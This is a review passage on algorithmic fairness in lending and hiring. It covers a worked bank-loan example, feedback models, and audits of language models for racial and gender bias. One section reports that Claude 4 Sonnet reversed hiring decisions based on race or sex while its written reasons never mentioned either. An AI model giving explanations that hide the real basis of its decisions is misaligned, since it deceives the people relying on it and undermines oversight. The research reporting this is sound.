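Using the same cutoff for every group makes the most money unless the bank pays for support. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove the corresponding result for bail. To best balance preventing violent crime against the cost of detention, a court should detain everyone above a single level of risk. If it also wants equal detention rates or equal false positive rates across races, it generally needs a different cutoff for each race.

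To equalise true positive rates, the bank must approve 77 per cent of the people in B who would repay, which is 409 people. It already approves 270 of them. To reach the other 139, it has to make about 231 loans in the middle band, because only six in ten people there repay. It would have to choose the borrowers at random. The extra loans lose 139 in total.

To equalize selection rates, the bank approves everyone in B's middle band. As a result, 180 more people in B repay and 120 more default than under a single cutoff. The bank then makes no profit from B, because the 450 repaid loans earn 450 and the 150 defaults cost 450.

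With support, the bank makes the same number of loans as with equal selection rates, but 60 fewer people default. The bank now gains 0.2 on each loan to the middle band instead of losing 0.6. Support follows Green's reply to the theorems, which was to change the conditions that produce the conflict, but it does not remove the conflict here. B's base rate rises from 53 to 59 per cent, still below A's 70, and the groups still differ in true positive rate, false positive rate and predictive value.

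Real credit scores give a better idea of the likely costs. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) used 301,536 American scores from 2003 and assumed a lender that breaks even when 82 per cent of borrowers avoid default. With one cutoff for all races, the lender would make 99.3 per cent of the greatest possible profit. It would make 92.8 per cent with equal true positive rates across races, 80.2 per cent if false positive rates also had to match, and 69.8 per cent with equal selection rates. Equal true positive rates cost the bank in the invented example about three-quarters as much as equal selection rates, but they cost this lender less than a quarter as much. One reason is that the invented example has only three bands, so the bank's first extra loan is as risky as its last, whereas a real lender could start with people just below its cutoff.

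### What counts as success

People who aim only to avoid bias can disagree about whether the single cutoff is biased. Those who agree with Hedden that fairness requires at most calibration will consider it unbiased, because the bank holds everyone to the same standard and 90 per cent of borrowers in each group repay. But people who judge bias by error rates will object that an applicant who would repay has a 77 per cent chance of getting a loan in group A and only a 51 per cent chance in group B.

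One objection to comparing error rates, which Raghavan attributes to Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, is that these rates depend on people far from the cutoff. Suppose 400 more people from B apply, each with a 0.2 chance of repaying. The bank rejects them all, and its other decisions stay the same. B's true positive rate falls from 51 to 44 per cent, because 80 of the new applicants would have repaid. The bank now looks less fair to B, although it has not changed its standard. This is a good reason not to treat a gap in true positive rates as proof of bias, but it doesn't change the fact that 260 people in B's original pool would have repaid and got no loan.

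Another measure is how the bank trades one kind of mistake against the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Babic and Johnson King think fairness requires caring equally about each group, and treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unfairness. With the same cutoff for both groups, the bank turns away 2.7 people who would have repaid for each borrower who defaults in A, and 8.7 in B. It could match the ratios by making 108 more loans in B, at a cost of about 65. But the bank's cutoff already gives a possible default the same weight in both groups. The ratios differ because more of B's applicants are in the lower bands, so the objection about people far from the cutoff applies here too.

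For people who aim at justice, the single cutoff fails because it gives B half as many loans as A, which widens the gap in wealth. Equal selection rates close the gap in loans, but a loan helps a borrower only if she can repay it. With equal rates, 180 more people in B repay and 120 more default than under the single cutoff. If a default harms a family as much as a repaid loan helps one, B gains the equivalent of 60 repaid loans. If a default does twice as much harm, B loses the same amount. Whether equal rates serve the justice aim therefore depends on how much a default damages people's later prospects, which the bank's accounts do not show.

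Under either assumption about defaults, support helps group B more than equal selection rates do, because more people repay and fewer default. Support also keeps a single cutoff, which people who want only to avoid bias may like. They could still object that the bank offers the support to only one group.

### Who bears the cost

With one cutoff, the harm from imperfect prediction falls mostly on the people in B who would have repaid but whom the bank rejects. Hardt, Price and Srebro present equal true positive rates as a way of moving this burden to the lender. A lender that has to approve the same share of creditworthy people in every group loses money when it predicts badly for one group, so it has a reason to improve its predictions by collecting better data about that group, which the people it rejects cannot do themselves.

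But if a regulator requires equal true positive rates without saying how to achieve them, the bank could leave its lending to B unchanged and reject about 204 people in A who have a 0.9 chance of repaying. The true positive rate would then be 51 per cent in both groups, and the bank would make a profit of about 418, compared with 401 if it lent more to B instead. A bank that cared only about profit would therefore comply in the way that harms people in A without helping anyone in B. The bank could also equalise selection rates by rejecting 300 of A's best applicants. Its profit would then be 360, the same as if it approved 300 more people in B.

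Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and argue that many methods for making models fair produce it. The methods maximise accuracy subject to equality between groups, so they often lower performance for the better-off group even when that doesn't help the worse-off one. Mittelstadt and his colleagues propose minimum rates instead. If the bank had to approve at least 77 per cent of creditworthy applicants in each group, it couldn't make the rejections in A and could comply only by lending more to B. Somebody would still have to choose the minimum, and a high one could be expensive for the lender.

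This is a serious objection, under either aim, to making equality between groups the only requirement. Someone who wants to avoid bias has no reason to welcome arbitrary rejections in A, and someone who wants justice for B sees the gap narrow without B getting any more loans.

If the bank lends more to B, its owners lose 139 or 180, and they may try to recover the money by charging all borrowers more. The extra lending also harms B itself, through 93 or 120 more defaults.

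Someone also has to pay for the support. Support brings in 60 more than one cutoff does, so the bank gains as long as it costs less than 0.2 for each of the 300 people. A bank that had already committed to equal selection rates could spend up to 0.8 on each person and be no worse off. If support costs more than that, a government or charity might have to pay.

The 200 people in A's middle band have the same scores as the people the bank helps, and they may ask why they get nothing. If the support works equally well for them and the bank offers it to both groups, the bank will approve 80 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B. The original rates were 60 and 30 per cent, so the gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 20. A person who aims at justice has to choose between helping everyone in the same position and making the groups' approval rates equal.

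All this assumes that support works. A credit score predicts who is likely to default, but not why or what would help. Raghavan describes a proposal by Barabas and colleagues to find out what lowers a person's risk by using causal inference, which estimates what an intervention would change. The people running a support programme would also misjudge who needs it, and the theorems apply to those mistakes too. But helping someone who would have managed without it usually does less harm than refusing a loan to someone who would have repaid.

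### Whether the recorded differences are real

So far we have assumed that the scores are accurate. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argue in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that people who choose a measure of fairness rely on an assumption of this kind, often without saying so. They distinguish the qualities a decision-maker would like to judge from the features it can observe. For example, a college may want students with grit but have only their answers to a questionnaire.

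Nobody can observe the underlying qualities directly, so the decision-maker has to make an assumption about them. Friedler and her co-authors consider two. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that people's records closely match their real qualities. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups are about the same in the qualities that matter, so any large gap between their records comes from how those qualities were measured.

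They then prove that each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the records are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly will also do so for people who really are similar in what the records measure. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them similar results will not discriminate. But if a college equalises admissions between groups that really do differ, it disadvantages applicants from the better-qualified group. If it trusts records that understate one group's abilities, its decisions will repeat the error.

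In the lending example, a single cutoff fits the first assumption and equal selection rates fit the second. Equal true positive rates depend partly on the first assumption, because calculating them requires a reliable record of who repaid.

The second assumption can also be a moral claim that the decision-maker should treat the groups as equal even though they differ, because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. Friedler and her co-authors use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the bank's results differ. If the scores are too low for B and people in its middle band really have a 0.9 chance of repaying, equal selection rates will lead to 60 defaults in B and a total profit of 720. If the scores are right and the bank treats the groups as equal for moral reasons, there will be 150 defaults and a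 profit of 360.

The bank could test the factual claim by lending to some people in the middle band and counting the defaults. In Bank Loan the data are accurate, so the bank would find that about four in ten default. People who want equal selection rates in that case have to rely on the moral claim, which test loans cannot prove or refute.

Hardt, Price and Srebro construct two cases in which group membership, score and outcome have exactly the same statistical relations. In one, the score relies on something like the language people speak at home, which predicts the outcome only because it reveals their group. In the other, it relies on something like wealth, which directly affects whether people repay. Many people would object more to the first score, but an auditor who looked only at groups, scores and outcomes could not tell the two cases apart.

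Neither assumption holds if a minority's real chance of repaying is lower than the majority's, but by less than its credit records suggest. Friedler and her co-authors allow for this possibility, but neither of their guarantees covers it well. A bank in that position would need to estimate how far the records are wrong.

They also point out that the right assumption can depend on the purpose of the decision. A college that rewards achievement at the time of admission may trust exam results, while one that wants to offset differences of social class may treat the classes as equal whatever the results show. Following John Roemer, they suggest asking at what point in life the playing field should be level, since after that point people are held responsible for their own choices. It is easier to argue for university entrance than for a 45-year-old's mortgage application, though the mortgage applicant's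 record may still show the effects of a bad school.

### Deriving a measure from a theory of justice

Theories of distributive justice usually say what individuals should get, whereas measures such as equal selection rates compare groups. Since no real system gives everyone exactly what a theory requires, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, recommend two tests: how far individuals' results depart from the ideal, and whether the departures fall more heavily on one group. Group measures are for the second test. A bank clerk who decided every loan by tossing a coin would pass that test, because neither group would do worse than the other, but would fail the first because many people who could repay would get nothing.

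The choice of theory affects the second test because it determines what counts as a departure. An egalitarian might say that all applicants who would repay are equally deserving and should get loans. Rejecting any of them is then a departure. A single cutoff rejects 23 per cent of the applicants who would repay in A and 49 per cent in B, so the egalitarian will want equal true positive rates.

To apply sufficientarianism, Hertweck and her co-authors compare the share of each group that reaches the required threshold. If the threshold is avoiding debt one cannot repay, the single cutoff is good for B, since 97 per cent of B's applicants avoid default, compared with 94 per cent of A's. With equal selection rates, the figure for B drops to 85 per cent. But if the threshold is owning a home, and people need a loan to buy one, a sufficientarian will have reason to oppose the single cutoff.

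Comparing the groups' average welfare with the threshold instead would be a mistake. If 95 per cent of a group had slightly less than they needed to survive and the other 5 per cent were very rich, the group's average could be above the threshold while almost everybody in it starved.

A third theory, maximin, is the general form of Rawls's difference principle and puts the worst-off person first. Hertweck and her co-authors suggest checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5 per cent, or whether the worst-off 5 per cent of each group fare equally well. If defaulting is the worst thing that can happen to an applicant, these checks count against equal selection rates, under which 150 of the 210 people who default belong to group B, compared with 30 of 90 under a single cutoff.

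This is useful because it makes a designer state what she thinks people are owed before she picks a measure. It does not settle which theory she should accept, and Hertweck and her co-authors warn against treating a good result on any group measure as proof of justice.

The decision also depends greatly on who counts as deserving. The egalitarian above counted only people who would repay now, which leaves out anyone who can't repay because of a bad school or a discriminating employer. Suppose she instead counts everyone who would have been able to repay in a just society, and believes there would be 700 such people in each group. To approve 77 per cent of them in B, the bank would have to make at least 540 loans there, almost as many as the 600 it makes in A.

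## Models of what each aim does over time

The lending example in the previous section covered only one round of loans. But a borrower who repays often gets a better credit score and a cheaper second loan, while one who defaults may find it hard to borrow for years. Lending rules also affect who applies, and hiring rules affect who trains. These changes show up in the data for the next round of decisions, and researchers call this a feedback effect. Because of it, a rule that looks fair today can widen the gap between two groups later, and one that looks biased can narrow it. This matters to people who want AI to advance social justice, since they judge a rule by its effects on society. It also matters to people who want AI to avoid bias, because their position would be easier to defend if old inequalities faded once decisions were unbiased.

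### Whether preferential hiring removes a stereotype

Economists studied the problem long before machine learning became common. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked what happens when a government makes employers promote two groups, B and W, at the same rate. In their model, the groups are equally talented. Each worker first decides whether to pay for the training a better job requires, which costs some workers more than others. An employer then sees the worker's group and the result of an imperfect test, but not whether the worker has trained. The employer promotes workers whose results meet a standard, and sets a stricter standard for a group if it believes fewer of that group's members have trained.

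A worker's incentive to train is the value of the better job multiplied by how much training raises the chance of getting it. The incentive is weak if the standard for that job is so strict that trained workers rarely meet it, or so lax that untrained workers meet it too. A stereotype about B workers can therefore confirm itself, much as Eidelson argued, by leading employers to set a strict standard that discourages them from training. No single employer can break the cycle, because workers train before they know who will assess them.

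A quota can make this worse, as in the following example, which meets Coate and Loury's conditions. Suppose the test gives a pass, a fail or an unclear result. Of the trained workers, 30 per cent get an unclear result and the rest pass. Of the untrained, 20 per cent get an unclear result and the rest fail. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. An employer gains 2 by promoting a trained worker and loses 3 by promoting an untrained one. Only 5 per cent of workers belong to B.

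Employers promote W workers with unclear results, so training raises a W worker's chance of promotion from 20 to 100 per cent. That gain is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and 56 per cent of W workers train. Employers reject B workers with unclear results, so training raises a B worker's chance from 0 to 70 per cent. That gain is worth 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and 49 per cent of B workers train. Given those shares, each policy is the most profitable one for employers.

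Then the government requires equal promotion rates. Because B is small, employers find it cheaper to promote more B workers than to promote fewer W workers. They promote every B worker with an unclear result and some who failed. This makes untrained B workers more likely to be promoted than before, so fewer B workers train, and employers must promote more of those who fail. The process settles when employers promote 21 per cent of the B workers who fail.

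| | W | B, no quota | B, with quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who train | 56% | 49% | 44% |
| Workers promoted | 65% | 34% | 65% |

The quota has closed the gap in jobs but widened the gap in skills. If the government lifts it, employers will go back to rejecting B workers whose test results are unclear. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium.

The same quota can also work. Suppose the better job is worth only 0.55, and an employer gains as much from promoting a trained worker as it loses from promoting an untrained one. Without a quota, 44 per cent of W workers and 38.5 per cent of B workers train. With the quota, the share of B workers who train rises to 44 per cent, and employers keep treating the groups alike after it ends. As a rule of thumb, a quota will remove the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if the average worker would find training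 a poor investment even when the incentive is strongest.

Coate and Loury also consider groups that start out unequal, as in Bank Loan, because one had worse schools. If employers' standards are already lenient, a modest preference for that group narrows the gap in jobs but widens the gap in skills. Coate and Loury generally favor paying disadvantaged workers a bonus for winning better jobs, which strengthens their incentive to train however strict the standard is. Paying employers to promote these workers can backfire, as a quota can, by lowering the standard too far. But if employers promote nobody from a group, a bonus is worth nothing to its members, and a quota may be the only way to make progress.

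In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) induced this kind of discrimination among laboratory participants playing firms and workers, then paid the firms for hiring from the disadvantaged group. The subsidies varied in size and duration, but all had nearly the same effect and practically eliminated discrimination. This is encouraging about how people behave during a programme, but the theory concerns the harder question of whether they continue to behave that way after it ends.

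### When a temporary rule is enough

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, describe a market in which a temporary rule always leads to lasting equality. Firms must hire the same share of each group for entry-level jobs. Workers then move to a permanent market, where the rule no longer applies and firms hire based on each worker's record. Hu and Chen assume the groups have the same natural abilities, but training costs less for members of a group that is already doing well.

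The entry rule brings in able members of the disadvantaged group whom the cost of training would otherwise have kept out. When they do good work, their group's standing rises, training becomes cheaper for the next generation, and more of that generation qualify. Eventually both groups reach the same level, and firms would hire equal shares of both even without the rule.

Hiring that ignores group membership does not have this result. If firms require the same training of everyone, members of the disadvantaged group need more ability than others to reach that level, because training costs them more. The inequality can last indefinitely even though every firm treats equally trained candidates equally. This is uncomfortable for people who aim only to avoid bias, because nothing in the hiring decision needs correcting.

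Hu and Chen also prove that, compared with group-blind hiring, the entry rule makes some people better off and nobody worse off, but only if firms still need more skilled workers. Where skilled jobs are scarce, some members of the advantaged group may lose out.

The two labour models differ mainly in what happens after a worker benefits from the preference. In Coate and Loury's model, a worker's reward depends on a single promotion, so a lenient standard can remove the reason to train. In Hu and Chen's, workers still have to perform well to earn the skilled wage later. A bank could do something similar by relaxing its standard for a small first loan and judging later applications by whether the borrower repaid. However, Hu and Chen's model is optimistic in assuming that only a group's standing makes training more expensive for its members, so that their disadvantage disappears as their standing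 improves. Bad schools can also make training more expensive, and they might not improve so readily.

### What lending rules do to credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether fairness rules for lending help the groups they are meant to protect. They measure help by the change in a group's average credit score after one round of loans. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If r is the chance of repaying, the expected change is

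75r − 150(1 − r) = 225r − 150,

which is positive when r is above two-thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even only when r is 0.8. It therefore turns away people with chances between 0.67 and 0.8, although on average a loan would improve their scores.

A rule that makes the bank lend to these people raises their group's average score. If the rule also makes the bank lend to people below two-thirds, each of those extra loans reduces the gain, and enough of them leave the average lower than it was at the start.

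In Liu and colleagues' model, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, as long as the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than the borrower does. Requiring equal selection rates lowers a minority's average score if the minority is small enough and approving its members at the majority's usual rate would harm them. Size matters because a bank meeting the requirement gives up less profit by lending more to a small minority than by lending less to the majority.

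Requiring equal true positive rates can go too far in the same way. It can also make the bank lend less to the minority than it otherwise would, if the bank's ordinary cutoff already reaches a larger share of the minority's good borrowers than of the majority's. This is possible when inequality within the minority is high. Neither rule is better in all circumstances, but both are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how likely members of the minority are to repay.

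The invented applicants from the previous section show how much the penalty for default matters. The table gives the average change in score across all 1,000 applicants in group B, the minority, if a repaid loan adds 75 points.

| Policy | A default costs 150 points | A default costs 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff | +15.8 | +17.3 |
| Equal true positive rates | +12.3 | +18.4 |
| Equal selection rates | +11.3 | +18.8 |
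| Support, then one cutoff | +24.8 | +29.3 |

Compared with a single cutoff, both fairness rules leave group B worse off when the penalty is larger and better off when it is smaller. Group A gains 31.5 or 34.5 points under every policy, so B falls further behind even when its scores rise. A designer who aims at justice has to decide whether B's progress or the gap between the groups matters more.

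Liu and colleagues applied their model to the American credit scores that Hardt, Price and Srebro had used, comparing Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered the Black group's average score, while equal true positive rates and profit maximisation did not. When the bank lost ten times as much, none of the policies lowered it, because a bank facing such losses lends to few people who are likely to default. The scores and repayment rates are real, but the changes in score are assumed, so the exercise shows only that the harm could occur among borrowers like these.

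The model also assumes that a refusal has no effect on the person refused, although Liu and colleagues explain how to add one. A family that cannot get a mortgage may keep paying rent and build no wealth, and its credit score would not reflect this. Counting that loss would strengthen the case for lending more to the minority.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank that knows how loans affect borrowers could directly maximise the improvement in the minority's average score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up, instead of following a fairness rule. This comes close to making social justice the model's objective. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that lets the user choose how much risk of long-term unfairness to tolerate and keeps the probability of returning an unfair model below that level.

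### Judging a system by inequality and power

A designer could track outcomes other than credit scores. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, propose judging an algorithm by its effect on inequality in the whole population. This standard covers people the algorithm never assesses and includes inequality within each group. They show that it can conflict with fairness defined as equal predictive value.

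In one example, half the members of each of two groups are productive workers, and an employer can identify them perfectly. Members of the advantaged group have an outside income of 1, members of the disadvantaged group have none, and a job adds 1. A subsidy leads the employer to hire everyone in the disadvantaged group and the productive members of the advantaged group. After the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only the productive workers in each group.

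| Worker | Income with subsidy | Income without |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

With the subsidy, only half the people hired from the disadvantaged group are productive, while everyone hired from the other group is. Without it, everyone hired from either group is productive. Abolishing the subsidy therefore makes hiring fairer by this measure, but raises the variance of incomes from 0.19 to 0.5.

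Kasy and Abebe found a similar conflict in the COMPAS data. They estimated how risk scores affected time in jail, then compared the actual scores with two alternatives. In one, they lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point. In the other, the scores predicted perfectly who would reoffend.

| | Adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
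|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value, Black and white defendants | 67%, 55% | 64%, 60% | 100%, 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black and white defendants | 49, 37 | 53, 29 | 66, 43 |
| Spread of days in jail (middle half of defendants) | 24 | 25 | 60 |

The adjusted scores produce the largest racial gap in predictive value but the smallest in jail time, about 12 days. Perfect prediction closes the gap in predictive value but leaves a 23-day gap in jail time, close to the actual one. It also makes jail time far more unequal among defendants overall. The estimates depend on the strong assumption that, among defendants with the same recorded features, the scores were unrelated to anything else that affected jail time.

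These results will not change the mind of someone who thinks an algorithm should not try to equalise incomes or jail time, but they show that such a person cannot expect more accurate prediction to reduce inequality as a side effect.

Kasy and Abebe's other test concerns power, and starts from who owns the data and who chooses the objective. They measure power by calculating how much weight a decision-maker would have to give each person's welfare for its decisions to be optimal. Suppose a loan costs a bank 2, and would be worth 10 to a minority applicant and 5 to a majority applicant. Lending only to the majority applicant is optimal only if each unit of benefit to that applicant counts for more than 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4, and each unit to the minority applicant for less than 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. In effect, the bank values the majority applicant's welfare at least twice as highly. The bank may only have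 been maximising profit, but an auditor can use the weights to show whom that objective favours.

### Estimating the cost of repair

A rule's effect on wealth is harder to predict when the groups start very far apart. *Beyond Fairness* (Lohia et al., 2022) cites a median net wealth of $184,000 for white Americans and $23,000 for Black Americans in 2019. Ordinary fairness methods take such differences as given, along with the small down payments and relatively high debts that result from them.

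So and colleagues start with history instead, using census data in their first case study to estimate how redlining affected the housing wealth people later accumulated. In the second, they model present-day mortgage decisions and calculate what it would cost for Black applicants who were refused a prime loan to be accepted. A government could use this estimate to budget for a reparation programme without asking any bank to lend at a loss. They present the method mainly as a tool for policy analysis, and say that algorithms alone cannot deliver reparations.

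Even a fully funded programme might not have a lasting effect. Derenoncourt and co-authors, cited by So and colleagues, followed the racial wealth gap from the abolition of slavery to 2020 and found that it had almost stopped closing by 1950. A single payment may not close it, because the groups accumulate wealth at different rates. Suppose a payment made two families equally rich, but one's wealth then grew by 4 per cent a year and the other's by 3 per cent. After 30 years the second family would have a quarter less than the first. A reparative lender would therefore have to consider what happens to borrowers after they buy, including whether their houses gain value as fast as other people's.

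### What simulations can establish

Recent work has made the models more realistic, but much of it still relies on invented borrowers. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), repaid loans increase borrowers' wealth, and a group's members apply more or less often depending on how the bank has treated the group. If a bank keeps refusing members of a minority, fewer of them may apply, which a model with a fixed pool of applicants would not capture. In an example from *FairSense* (2025), a lender starts with equal selection rates, but defaults gradually lower the weaker group's scores until the system becomes unfair. The strength of this effect depends on the penalty for default and the approval threshold. In the synthetic data of *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025), gaps in credit scores persisted even when lenders used fair models.

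Real lending records are hard to use because a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reports that, in a simulated market, fairness methods hampered by these missing outcomes did not correct unfairness in the population as a whole. A method designed for the problem was as fair as one that had every outcome. According to *Simulating Eutopia*, credit datasets also record what happened under a single lending rule, so they do not show how people would have responded to a different rule. Researchers cannot easily test other rules on real people, because measuring long-term harm would mean using rules they expect to hurt people, which is unethical and conflicts with fair-lending regulations.

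Simulations and proofs can still refute sweeping claims. Liu and colleagues show that equal selection rates do not always help the group with the lower rate, and Hu and Chen show that a temporary preference can have permanent effects. The models also identify which facts the answer depends on, such as how much harm a default does and whether later rewards depend on performance. A particular bank cannot determine from the models which case it is in. Liu and colleagues model only a single round, partly because, over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might matter more than the bank's decisions.

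A bank could learn what a loan does to people's wealth and credit by following applicants just above and just below its cutoff for several years. The two groups are much alike, except that only those above the cutoff got the loan. The bank would learn little about applicants far below the cutoff, or about how a new lending rule would change who applies.

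## Experiments on language models and image generators

Researchers can rarely test decision rules on real applicants, but they can show a language model the same invented applicant thousands of times. In a paired test, they give the model two prompts that differ only in the applicant's name, stated race or stated sex. If the answers differ systematically, that change must have caused the difference.

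Economists devised this method to study human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, but a model can assess each version without having seen the other.

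A paired test detects disparate treatment but little else. The single cutoff in the invented lending example approved 60 per cent of the majority and 30 per cent of the minority. It would still pass a paired test, because changing an applicant's group without changing her score never changes the decision. The test therefore suits the aim of avoiding bias much better than the aim of advancing justice. If a model favours the disadvantaged group, people who only want to avoid bias will count that as a failure, but people who want to advance justice may welcome it.

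### Early tests of instructions not to discriminate

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) had models advise a law professor on whether to admit students to a popular class. The students' grades and test scores came from a 1990s survey of American law students. The models judged each student twice, once as Black and once as white. In some runs, the professor added that the recommendation must be fair and in no way based on race or gender. In others, the model also wrote out how to avoid discrimination before it answered.

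Without the professor's instruction that race should make no difference, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit the Black version of a student. When it was given the instruction and reasoned before answering, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black version.

The result also depended on how much the model had been trained with human feedback, which rewards it for answers people rate highly. After 50 steps of this training, the largest model still favoured white students by about 15 points when given the instruction. With the same instruction, the gap disappeared at around 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model favoured Black students by 10 points. Ganguli and colleagues take no position on which outcome is best, but say that favouring Black students may be desirable where a decision is meant to correct historical injustice and local law allows it.

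In another of their experiments, a more exact instruction worked better. The models had to fill in a missing pronoun in sentences about people such as nurses. When given the percentage of women in each occupation and told to use pronouns in that proportion, the largest model complied almost perfectly. When told to avoid stereotypes, it mostly wrote "their". A designer could therefore get either result, but had to specify whether the pronouns should reflect the actual share of women in each occupation.

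In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a model from the AI company Anthropic, where they worked. They gave it 70 decisions, including whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or go on a date with someone. Without special instructions, the model was more likely to answer yes for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely to answer yes for people over 60. The racial preferences were much smaller when only a name indicated race, and for Black people the difference was then too small to distinguish from chance.

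Adding a sentence to the prompt removed most of these differences. The best additions were statements that discrimination was illegal and requests to imagine a profile without the person's protected traits. The average remaining preference would raise a 50 per cent chance of a yes to about 54 per cent, and the decisions otherwise changed little.

Tamkin and colleagues could not establish where the preferences came from. They suggest that training examples meant to counteract racism and sexism may have taught the model to favour the groups those examples defended. If so, an attempt to avoid bias unintentionally produced something like affirmative action.

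### Hiring tests with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that warnings against bias often fail once the prompt includes the details that a real employer would supply, even though the earlier results had suggested that a well-worded prompt could solve the problem. They tested four such warnings on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Racial gaps were close to zero when the prompt contained little besides the résumé and the warning.

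Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some versions they also told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same when they deleted the phrases about diversity taken from the careers page of Meta, one of the companies they used, so those phrases don't seem to explain the gaps.

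The models' written reasons did not reveal the preference. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. A company that wants to avoid bias could therefore read every explanation and find nothing wrong. The hidden preference is also a problem for a company that wants to favour a disadvantaged group, because it should justify that publicly to rejected applicants, and it cannot justify a preference it does not know about.

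Karvonen and Marks got more reliable results by editing the models' internal activity. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about white people, and found the direction that leads from one average to the other. Let v be an activation, u that direction, scaled to length 1, and b the midpoint between the two averages along it. The edit replaces v with

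v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose the averages lie at 2 and 4 along the direction, so b is 3. The edit moves activations at 2.1 and 3.8 to 3, which leaves the model much less information about race to use. The same method works for sex. In the edited models, the remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5, even when the only clue to race was a college whose students are mostly Black or mostly white. The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also requires access to a model's internals, so an employer who rents a closed model cannot use it.

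### Why audits disagree about the direction of bias

Hiring audits from 2026 have reached different results. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models more than 24,000 pairs of profiles. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) covers hiring and pay, while *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varies the wording of the job advertisement. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

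| Audit | What differed between versions | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college, with company details | Interview or not | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Callback or not | GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points; later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.0 |
| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | Name | Hiring and pay | Women up to three times as likely to be hired, but at lower pay |
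| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words | Salary estimate | 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for men |
| *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* | Stated identity and wording of the advertisement | Recruiter's score | Some wordings lowered scores for women or for candidates who were not white |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Name | Rating, yes or no, and ranking | No reliable difference by race or sex |

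Some of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Among OpenAI's models, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini had no clear preference. They think developers' training first reversed the bias and later reduced it. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was their only model from 2023, so the claim of a reversal relies heavily on it.

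The bias also depends on what the model is asked for, since the same models can favour women in hiring and still recommend paying them less. This may be because a recommended salary is partly a forecast of what employers will pay. A model could then be accurately describing an unjust labour market, much as the algorithm in Bank Loan accurately predicts repayment, and an employer who followed its advice would keep the pay gap going.

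Some paired audits vary more than the trait being tested. Keita and colleagues also gave the male versions words such as "decisive" and the female versions words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When both versions used the same descriptive words, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

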